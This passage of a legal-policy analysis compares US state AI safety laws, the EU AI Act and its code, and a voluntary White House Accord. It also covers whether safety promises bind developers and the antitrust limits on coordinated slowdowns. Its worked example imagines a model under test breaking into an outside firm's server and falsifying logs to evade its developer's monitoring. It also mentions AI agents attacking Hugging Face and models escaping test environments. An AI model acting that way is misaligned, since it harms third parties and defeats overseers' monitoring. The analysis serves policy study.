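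The penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. New York also has a specialised office, DIGIT, within its Department of Financial Services to run the system. A large developer needs DIGIT's agreement to send its internal-risk summaries on a different schedule, whereas in California it only has to announce the change. DIGIT can also write rules that require additional reports or publications. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

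Illinois' SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further in checking compliance. Large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year from 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's client note *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the duty to have a framework starts on the same day and disclosures to the state start a year earlier. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

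Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as a shift from trusting companies' reports about themselves to having someone else verify them. The Accord's signatories have also promised to hire outside auditors, but they have not promised to share the results outside the company. Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026) reports that developers in Illinois must publish a redacted audit report and send copies to the state. A company that sets itself undemanding rules can still pass either kind of audit.

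Two California bills, as drafted in 2025, would regulate those who check AI systems. SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Early versions offered the developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over harm, which would give companies a reason to seek certification voluntarily. Verifiers competing for developers' business might be lenient to win it. AB 1405 addresses part of that problem by requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and giving the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither draft limited how fast developers could build models.

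### The EU's voluntary code and compulsory duties

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, carries this risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that condition or of learning that it will.

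Under Article 55, the developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties go beyond disclosure, so a company that accurately describes a serious risk but does nothing about it would breach the duty to mitigate, even though it would meet much of what a transparency law requires.

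The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to do all this in more detail than the Act does. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The companies that signed in the summer of 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the Act requires.

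Signing the code mainly makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, while a company that hasn't signed must explain how its own methods meet the Act's requirements and can expect more requests for information. The Commission also considers commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance, but signatories know roughly what the regulator will look for.

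Meta signed the White House Accord and refused the European code, yet the European rules bind it more tightly. All the duties in Article 55 still apply to Meta despite its refusal, whereas it would have had no obligations under the Accord if it had not signed. Microsoft signed the code but not the Accord.

### Seven points of comparison

The table compares the Accord, as the joint statement with the most specific promises, with the state laws and the European rules.

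| | The Accord | State laws | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who fixes the content** | The signatories, with the White House | The legislature sets the subjects; the company sets its own thresholds | The Act sets the duties; the code adds detail for signatories |
| **Who receives it** | The company's own board committee | The public for frameworks and transparency reports; a state office for incidents and internal risks | The Commission's AI Office |
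| **Timing** | None in the text; on 3 December the White House announced deadlines for some of the promises | At release, every quarter, and 72 hours or 15 days after an incident | Two weeks to notify; under the code, a report on each model before release and 2 to 15 days for incidents |
| **Required detail** | General aims | Listed subjects and summaries of results | Technical documentation, test results and risk assessments |
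| **Duty to update** | None stated | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days in California and New York | Documentation kept up to date |
| **Access to evidence** | An auditor that the company hires | Unredacted documents kept for five years in California and New York; auditors in Illinois from 2028 | The Commission can demand documents and test the model itself |
| **Sanction** | None stated | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeats in New York | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model |

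The public can read a company's safety framework and cite it against the company, but incident reports and internal-risk summaries go to a few officials who must protect them. California and New York also let companies redact published documents for reasons such as trade secrets or national security, as long as they explain the redactions where possible. An ordinary reader can therefore learn less from a filing than from the company's own blog post about the same event, although an official will know more.

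Officials may have trouble checking what companies send them. New York has set up a research centre at Binghamton University to test advanced AI systems independently because, as Governor Kathy Hochul put it, "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word." But the centre can only study what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, so it cannot study unreleased models. The European Commission has much more power to check, since it can request access to a model and have outside experts examine it.

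The maximum fines also differ greatly. For a hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million is 0.002% of revenue, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times as much. The company might treat the Californian fine as a minor expense, though it would probably mind the lawsuit and the publicity more.

Joint statements are faster than legislation. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that New York's legislature passed the original bill in the summer of 2025 and that Hochul signed it that December after scaling back some of its requirements. The amendments followed in March 2026, and the law takes effect about a year and a half after the first vote. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and by the end of September six companies had signed a text that dealt with AI models hacking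 into other people's systems. The statutes barely address that problem, as a worked example shows.

### A break-in that hurts nobody

Suppose a company is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills on a dummy network. Somebody has left an internet connection open by mistake. The model finds it, breaks into the server of an outside logistics firm and copies some files. The firm spends $200,000 on repairs, and nobody is hurt.

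The Accord covers this event directly. Its signatories promise to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal. The company would have broken that promise. Its internal team would have to get the fault fixed and would report to the board committee. But no clause requires the company to tell the logistics firm, an authority or the public.

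SB 53 requires companies to tell an authority about an incident only if it is a "critical safety incident", which the statute defines in four ways. Unauthorised access counts only if it is to the frontier model's weights and results in death or bodily injury. In this case, the model got into somebody else's server and nobody was injured. Loss of control over a model also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

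Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the model's conduct fits part of that definition, since the model carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the $200,000 loss is far too small, at one five-thousandth of the $1 billion in the statute. A lawyer could argue that a small harm may still result from a catastrophic risk, but that would strain a definition built around very large losses.

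That leaves a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts even if no one is hurt, but the deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The model in the example used an open connection and deceived nobody at the company, so the company would probably have no duty to report the break-in.

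Now suppose the model also falsified its activity log so that the company's monitoring software would miss the connection. This looks like deception against the developer. The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't help the company, because it was testing the model's ability to hack, not its willingness to deceive. But the company would still be the first to decide whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, before any regulator knew about it.

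If the company concluded at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027 that it had discovered a critical safety incident, its report would be due in New York within 72 hours, by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and in California within 15 days, by 16 March. If it concluded that the log was a minor matter, neither deadline would apply, so New York's shorter deadline is an improvement only for events that meet the definition.

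New York's RAISE Act has a further gap because it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A company that built and tested an unreleased model entirely in California could argue that it didn't have to report to New York, even if the model had deceived its developers.

Legislators deliberately narrowed these definitions. According to a California Assembly analysis, the changes to SB 53 included reducing certain incident categories "to those that actually result in harm". New York State Senate records show that the state's original bill included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law dropped that test, which the break-in might well have met.

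There are reasons for a narrow definition. Hochul objected that New York's original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company needs to know what to report, and an office that receives hundreds of trivial reports may miss a serious one. But regulators should want to hear about a break-in even if nobody is injured, because it can expose a fault before the fault hurts anyone. Reports that come only after a death or a billion-dollar loss lose much of their value as early warnings.

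The European rules might cover the break-in. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A loss of $200,000 may not be serious enough to qualify. But if the copied files contained personal data, the company might have to consider the fundamental rights provision. A similar attack on a power company could count as a disruption of critical infrastructure.

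The Code of Practice makes a report more likely, because it sets a separate five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. A signatory would find it hard to argue that its model's attack on another company was outside the code's scope, though it could still dispute whether the breach was serious. It could also point out that the model was unreleased, since the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a developer's duties last throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. Until the Commission or a court settles such a case, a developer could reasonably argue that it need not report.

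The break-in could still become known in California in other ways. If the company discussed it in an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, it would send a confidential summary of that assessment to the Office of Emergency Services. A safety employee could tell the attorney general if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger, and SB 53 forbids the company to retaliate. If the company had promised in its own framework to report every unauthorised intrusion, it would have to do so or risk a fine.

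Each signatory of the Accord could make a simple improvement by committing in its safety framework to report any unintended access to an outside system within 72 hours, whether or not anyone is hurt. California could then enforce that commitment against any signatory that is a large frontier developer, without amending SB 53. In New York, DIGIT can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, although companies might challenge a rule that went far beyond the incidents defined in the statute.

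### Does any filing duty govern speed?

The American filing duties do not limit how fast a company can improve its models. A transparency report is due "before, or concurrently with" a release, so the company can publish both together. California has no waiting period, and no official has to approve the report. A report that described an alarming increase in capability could still comply with the law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents this as the point of the statute, which builds evidence for future regulation "without freezing a technology" that many people consider important to science and the economy.

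One provision of New York's law is, for practical purposes, a registration requirement rather than a licensing requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers matters such as the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and the section gives the office no power to refuse it because a model is too dangerous. A company that failed to file for a whole year would owe $365,000, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs and any other penalties.

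The original RAISE Act did include a substantive limit, which prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", in the text CounselStack preserves. The amendments removed this prohibition before it took effect. It would have applied only to deployment, so a company could still have trained a more capable model and used it internally. Since Amodei's main concern is AI systems that speed up work on their successors inside a company, a ban on release would have missed much of the problem.

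The state laws can still affect pace indirectly. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer to follow its own framework, which must cover how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. If Anthropic put its 14-day wait into its framework as a protection against catastrophic risk, it could be fined up to $1 million per violation in California for skipping the wait. California's law does not currently require such a wait, however, and Anthropic could later remove it if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

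A joint standard could enter the frameworks in a similar way. SB 53 requires each framework to describe the company's approach to "industry-consensus best practices". If the Accord's signatories agreed that a certain safety test should come before further training, every large developer would have to explain how it dealt with such practices, though it could say it had decided against that test.

The European rules come closer to governing speed. A company must mitigate systemic risks, which may take time, and the Commission can restrict a model's release or order its recall when it finds serious grounds for concern. The code goes further. Its signatories undertake to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which could in principle stop a training run. However, signatories largely define what counts as acceptable, and the code sets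 no minimum time between models. A company could train more capable models as often as it could satisfy the Commission about its safeguards.

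## Can a developer be held in law to a voluntary statement?

A developer can sometimes be held to a voluntary statement, but American law is better at punishing companies for false statements than at making them keep voluntary promises. A company that falsely claims to have an external auditor is exposed under several laws, and faces much more legal risk than one that sincerely promises to hire an auditor and then changes its mind. Anthropic is a good test case because it has made more specific promises than its rivals and now has public shareholders who can sue if it misleads them. Its shares began trading on 19 November, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

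### Contract: what did anyone get in exchange?

A promise normally becomes a contract when the parties intend to bind themselves, the terms are definite enough for a court to apply, and each side gives something in exchange ("consideration"). Only the parties and any outsiders they clearly meant to benefit can sue to enforce it.

The Accord does badly on this test. Its text gives the companies no benefit for signing, such as money or protection from lawsuits. They arguably exchanged promises with one another, which can count as consideration, but there is little sign that they meant to bind themselves. The text uses "should" throughout, according to AI Central, a newsletter critical of the Accord. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a "statement of principles" with voluntary commitments. Even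 Trump's description of it as "morally" binding would help a company argue that it isn't legally binding.

Anthropic's six-week delay is even further from a contract, because the company announced it publicly and asked for nothing in return. A court can occasionally enforce a promise made without consideration if the company should have expected somebody to rely on it, that person did, and only enforcement would avoid injustice. A small developer might postpone its own training run because Anthropic had postponed one, and lose a customer as a result. It would struggle to show that Anthropic should have expected this, because Anthropic's delay did not depend on anyone else joining in.

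Contract law becomes more useful once a signatory hires its auditor. The auditor can then insist on whatever access the company has agreed to give, but the public can't, and the two parties can agree to change the terms at any time. The government could also write the Accord's controls into its contracts for buying AI services, which would supply the exchange that the Accord lacks. Rivals could supply it too by making each other binding promises to slow down, but they might then breach competition law.

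### Consumer protection and the FTC inquiry

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Only the FTC can sue under section 5, so customers and competitors have to sue under other laws.

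The FTC has applied this test to voluntary schemes before. It brought cases against several companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary arrangement, since ended, for transferring personal data from the European Union to the United States. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertised its compliance with the Accord without hiring an auditor could face a deception claim.

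Vague claims are much safer for a developer because courts generally disregard puffery, meaning boasts that no reasonable customer would rely on. In September an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. "Strongest" sounds like advertising, and "some of" makes the claim even harder to disprove. A statement that Anthropic tests every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons would be easier to disprove, because one untested release would make it false.

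The main obstacle for promises about pacing is materiality. A hospital might choose a chatbot because outsiders have tested it, but few people subscribe to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, because Anthropic promises to delay its successor. Amodei's essays are also largely arguments about public policy, which the US constitution protects more strongly than advertising. But the line between the two is not always clear. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court let a case proceed over Nike's public defence of working conditions at its suppliers' factories, because a company's factual claims about its own operations can count as commercial speech. By that reasoning, Amodei's forecasts are opinion, while his statement that Anthropic has delayed pre-training is a factual claim about its business.

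On 30 September a senior official confirmed to ABC News that the FTC was investigating alleged unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and possible harm to consumers. The agency opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

Two weeks later the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to an Axios report cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds marketing materials. These matter because a deception case needs a public claim to compare with the facts. Engadget also reports that the FTC plans to question top executives, and AI Central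 writes that it wants testimony from METR. The agency has declined to say more, and no complaint or settlement appears to be public.

The inquiry may do little to pace AI development. According to AI Central, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors. He could therefore punish companies for exaggerated safety claims without wanting them to slow development.

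For a first deceptive claim, the FTC usually seeks an order requiring the company to stop. If the company breaks the order, it can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. An order could make a voluntary promise binding, for example by requiring a company that had lied about having an auditor to hire one and prove it. States can act too. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, Engadget reports.

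### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its public prospectus on 26 October. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report. Anthropic writes in the prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Amodei says broadly the same in his essays, but more vividly. In September he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment failures as ordinary business problems.

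The difference is larger on pacing. Amodei wrote in September that "we must slow the pace". In its prospectus, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic warns that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of less cautious rivals. Zvi reads the filing as committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators but not to any slowdown that its rivals don't share. He also reads recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei most wants to slow, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. Investors have reason to dislike delays, since Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue.

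Anthropic's spending plans also assume rapid growth. A draft prospectus in September put planned spending on data centres and chips at $518 billion (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). By mid-November the company's commitments had reached nearly $901 billion, with about $71 billion due by the end of September 2027 (Ghaffary and Forgash, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma*, 2026). The company can use those chips to serve customers or do safety research, so the spending is compatible with a slower pace, but it would make a long slowdown very expensive.

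Anthropic has tried to explain the apparent contradictions. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, it said its call for a slower pace was largely about future models that could fully automate AI research, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. It also argues it has to build more powerful AI to make AI safer, as The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports. These explanations may seem convenient, but they make it harder to prove that either the essays or the prospectus were false.

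Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, pressed Anthropic on the same tension in a letter of 27 October. She contrasted the company's warnings of catastrophe and Amodei's calls for a slowdown with its plan to raise money for "rapid growth", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding*. She asked ten questions and wanted answers by 3 November, according to Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026). *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026) reports that the questions covered whether Anthropic's safety controls match its models' capabilities, how the share sale would affect the risks, and the company's non-cancellable spending.

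Anthropic did not immediately comment, and no reply appears to be public. On 18 November Warren complained that the company "fails to answer for the potential threats" to retirement savings and the financial system (Common Dreams, *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat to 'Entire Financial*). As a member of the minority party, she couldn't compel it to answer. In October a Republican senator, Bernie Moreno, had made the opposite complaint, calling Amodei's approach alarmist (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*).

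### When does a safety statement mislead investors?

People who bought shares issued in the offering can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act if the prospectus contained a material falsehood or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. For statements made elsewhere, including essays, investors rely on Rule 10b-5. They must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the falsehood caused them a loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also sue, without having to prove a loss.

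The long list of risks in Anthropic's S-1 helps to protect the company from lawsuits. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, says in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that disclosures signed off by the SEC limit the company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. Anthropic also states that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. An investor who has read that statement would find it hard to claim that they bought shares on a promise of safety.

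A company's warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, on the argument that it had done this with a security flaw. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents in its prospectus, which reduced that danger.

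A statement of general aspirations is rarely enough to support a legal claim. Shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard over its public commitment to ethics after its chief executive broke the company's ethics code. An appeals court rejected the case in 2017 because the code expressed aspirations.

Buyers might have had a claim if Anthropic had decided on its six-week delay before selling the shares and hidden it, but techtrenches.dev notes that the prospectus disclosed a delay. If Anthropic instead broke its promise and started pre-training in December, investors would have to show that the promise was false when Anthropic made it. Federal law gives listed companies extra protection for statements about future plans, though not for those in an initial offering. Investors would also have to show a loss, but the shares might well rise on news of an earlier model, so investors are poorly placed to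 enforce a promise to slow down.

When investors do have a case, the sums at stake can far exceed a regulator's fine. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to Common Dreams. A 1% fall in the value of shares worth that much is $813 million, over 800 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. Public pension funds often lead such lawsuits. In October New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees some of these funds, asked Anthropic to postpone its listing until it had addressed concerns about safety and the pace of development, according to Reuters' *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*.

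### California's ban on false statements about risk

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their published safety framework. The state doesn't need to find a customer or investor who relied on the statement. Neither ban covers a statement that was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, as with SB 53's filing duties.

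The ban extends beyond official filings, so a false claim in an essay or a podcast could count. The attorney general would have a strong case if Anthropic announced that its auditor had approved its controls against models hacking power stations when the auditor had found them inadequate. If Anthropic had said only that it hoped to have excellent controls, there would be little to disprove.

The main obstacle is that the statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, so a false claim about when training began might fall outside the definition. Anthropic would find that hard to argue, though, since it presents its delay as a safety measure. A promise that a large developer has written into its safety framework is easier to enforce, because the state can sue over the breach itself.

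### Directors and the board committee

Shareholders can sue on a company's behalf when its directors breach their duties to it. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most important risks and to respond to warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder's case proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

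The board committee that the Accord calls for could help directors in such a case, because it is a monitoring system. But its records will also show what the directors knew. If an auditor reported that a model could escape its test environment and the committee did nothing for six months, shareholders would have much stronger evidence against the directors. Breaking the Accord would not be enough by itself. Shareholders would still have to prove that the directors acted in bad faith, which is much harder than proving poor judgement, and that the company suffered harm.

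Shareholders could also sue because a company kept its promise and lost money. The law firm Holland & Knight lists directors' duties among the legal risks of pacing agreements. Anthropic's directors have more protection than most because the company is a public benefit corporation. They must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. An investor who objected to a six-week delay would have a weak case.

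The same freedom protects directors who decide to go faster. Members of the public can't sue over how directors balance competing interests, and shareholders in a listed company can sue only if they hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Outside shareholders can't easily vote the directors out either. According to Zvi, the founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board.

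### Three sentences put to the test

The table shows how these laws would apply to three sentences that a large, listed developer might publish outside its safety framework.

| | "We will hire an external auditor by 31 December" | "We are committed to safety" | "We will delay training by six weeks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract** | No claim unless somebody gave something in exchange | No claim | No claim unless somebody gave something in exchange |
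| **FTC Act** | Possible if the company used the promise to win customers | Very unlikely; too vague | Weak; few customers would care |
| **Securities law** | Possible if the company never meant to do it and investors lost money | Very unlikely; an aspiration | Possible on the same terms, but a breach may raise the share price |
| **SB 53** | Possible if the promise misled people about how the company manages catastrophic risk | Unlikely, unless the company knew of facts that made it misleading | Possible if the company presented an invented delay as protection against catastrophic risk |
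| **Company law** | A missed deadline may help show that directors ignored a risk | No claim by itself | Directors can usually change their minds |

The promise to hire an auditor is the most enforceable of the three. On 1 January anyone can ask for the auditor's name, and a company that made one up would be lying about a present fact, which is much easier to prove than an insincere promise. The promise is still easy to evade, because a company could keep it by hiring a friendly consultant on 30 December and giving them little access.

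"We are committed to safety" is nearly useless in court because no single event would prove it false. It could become risky for a company that also makes more specific claims, for example if it told customers that a safety team reviewed every release after it had disbanded the team. Even then, the case would depend mainly on the claim about the team.

The promise to delay training leaves out the original start date, so a company could announce a delay to a run that was never going to start sooner. Only internal documents would show whether the delay was real. The FTC can demand them before it sues, but investors usually have to wait until a judge lets their case proceed. A better promise would be "We have not started pre-training our next model and will not start before 15 January", with an outside evaluator to confirm it.

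### Why lawyers prefer vague promises

Suppose a company sees a 10% chance of missing a deadline, and a 20% chance that missing it would lead to a lawsuit costing $100 million. With these invented numbers, stating the deadline costs the company an average of 0.1 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $2 million. Leaving the deadline out brings that cost close to zero, so the company's lawyers will recommend the vague version unless the company would gain noticeably more goodwill from customers or officials with the precise one.

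Precise promises are also easier for politicians to quote. In a letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded them that in 2025 Meta had said "we will stop development" if it could not mitigate a critical risk, and that OpenAI had made a similar promise. He told them to "stand by your words". Anthropic had already removed a precise commitment to pause from its safety policy in February 2026 and substituted goals that it calls nonbinding (itbb, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*). In June, soon after submitting its draft prospectus, it made a statement that no court could enforce, writing only that "it would be good for the world to have the option" to slow or pause (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*).

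Companies are sometimes vague in good faith, since they often don't know how long safety work will take. But legal exposure helps make a precise promise believable, because a rival deciding whether to slow down has more reason to trust a company that would be penalized for lying. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith is a sensible compromise, because it protects a company that makes an honest mistake. Lawmakers could also require every frontier developer to publish the planned start dates of its major training runs, so that no company could reduce its exposure by saying less than its rivals.

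## Can rival developers lawfully agree to slow down?

Rival developers can lawfully lobby together for a slowdown and warn each other about dangerous model behaviour, and they can probably adopt a common safety test. But if they agree on when to train or release their models, they risk breaking antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses. Prosecutors who suspect a cartel look for the same mutual promises, monitoring and penalties that would make pacing work in the earlier payoff example. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had just raised as a possibility.

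### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids agreements that restrain trade. It does not apply to a company acting alone. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's September pause therefore raise no problem under section 1, as long as each company made its own decision. However, an agreement need not be written, and courts can infer one from how companies behave.

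Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the Act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. They condemn some agreements outright ("per se") without examining their effects, including price fixing, bid rigging and bare agreements between rivals to produce less. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The challenger must first show substantial harm to competition. The companies can then argue that the agreement also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible, and the challenger can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Challengers often fail at the first step, which is why Holland & Knight treats the choice between the two methods as decisive for pacing agreements.

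It isn't obvious which method a court would choose. Developers that agreed to delay their next models would be improving their products more slowly, without raising prices or selling fewer subscriptions. A court could treat that as a limit on output or as something new that deserves a closer look. Holland & Knight think the form of the agreement would matter a great deal. A promise to slow down collectively would look much worse than a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

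If an agreement to slow down is illegal, a company can face a criminal fine of up to $100 million and an executive up to ten years in prison, although prosecutors normally keep criminal charges for plain cartels. Customers can also sue for three times their losses. In a hypothetical case where an illegal six-month delay made a subscription worth $1 a month less to each of 10 million subscribers, the loss would be $60 million and the damages $180 million. The court could make any one of the companies pay the whole sum.

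### From petitions to training dates

Joint petitions to government are the safest kind of cooperation. Under a doctrine the Supreme Court began to develop in *Noerr* (1961), rivals may lobby together for a law even if they hope it will hurt their competitors. The employees' letter is a clear example, and a joint request for a compulsory waiting period would be another. Even the subscribers suing four developers over the alleged slowdown do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

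The doctrine protects competitors who jointly ask for legislation, but not every method they might use to press for it. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington had stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal outright, although its purpose was to get legislation passed. If developers jointly stopped training until Congress regulated them, they could expect the same ruling.

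Sharing safety findings is nearly as safe legally. If Google discovers that a model can evade a common type of monitoring and warns Anthropic, both can still compete as hard as they like. Critics of a special antitrust exemption make this point too. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that several antitrust experts cited an earlier statement by the US authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information.

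Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The legal risk grows when the information reveals commercial plans, such as when a company's next model will be ready, but a company can explain how a model escaped a test environment without disclosing those plans.

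Courts usually judge shared tests under the rule of reason, because standards can help customers compare products. But a company can also misuse a test to harm a rival. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held a standards society liable after an executive of a boiler-parts maker used his position there to have a rival's safety device declared unsafe. A test for AI models would need objective criteria and people without a commercial stake to apply them.

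Whether an agreement is lawful also depends on what the companies agree to do with the results. If they agree only to run the same test and publish their scores, each remains free to release its model. Agreeing not to release any model that fails would remove that freedom, although the companies could defend this more easily if the test identified a specific danger. Amodei's proposed limits would go further. Holland & Knight give the example of a checkpoint at which a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate must pass alignment checks before its developer continues.

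The agreements that would do the most to pace development also carry the most legal risk. One example is an agreement that nobody will start pre-training before 15 January, because it directly fixes when each company can improve its product. Other examples are a shared ceiling on computing power or on the use of AI to build better AI.

### Carmakers, engineers and the safety defence

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association. It alleged that they had conspired since at least 1953 to delay pollution controls, partly by agreeing not to install new devices before a set date. The companies denied it and settled that autumn through a consent decree, which a court can enforce. The decree prohibited them from agreeing on installation dates or exchanging confidential research on emission controls. For a time, they also could not submit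 joint statements about emission standards to an agency without its permission.

The alleged agreement resembles pacing in that rivals decided together when a technology would reach the market. But the carmakers allegedly delayed a protective technology, whereas AI developers would be delaying a dangerous one. The case has little weight as a precedent because no court decided whether the allegations were true.

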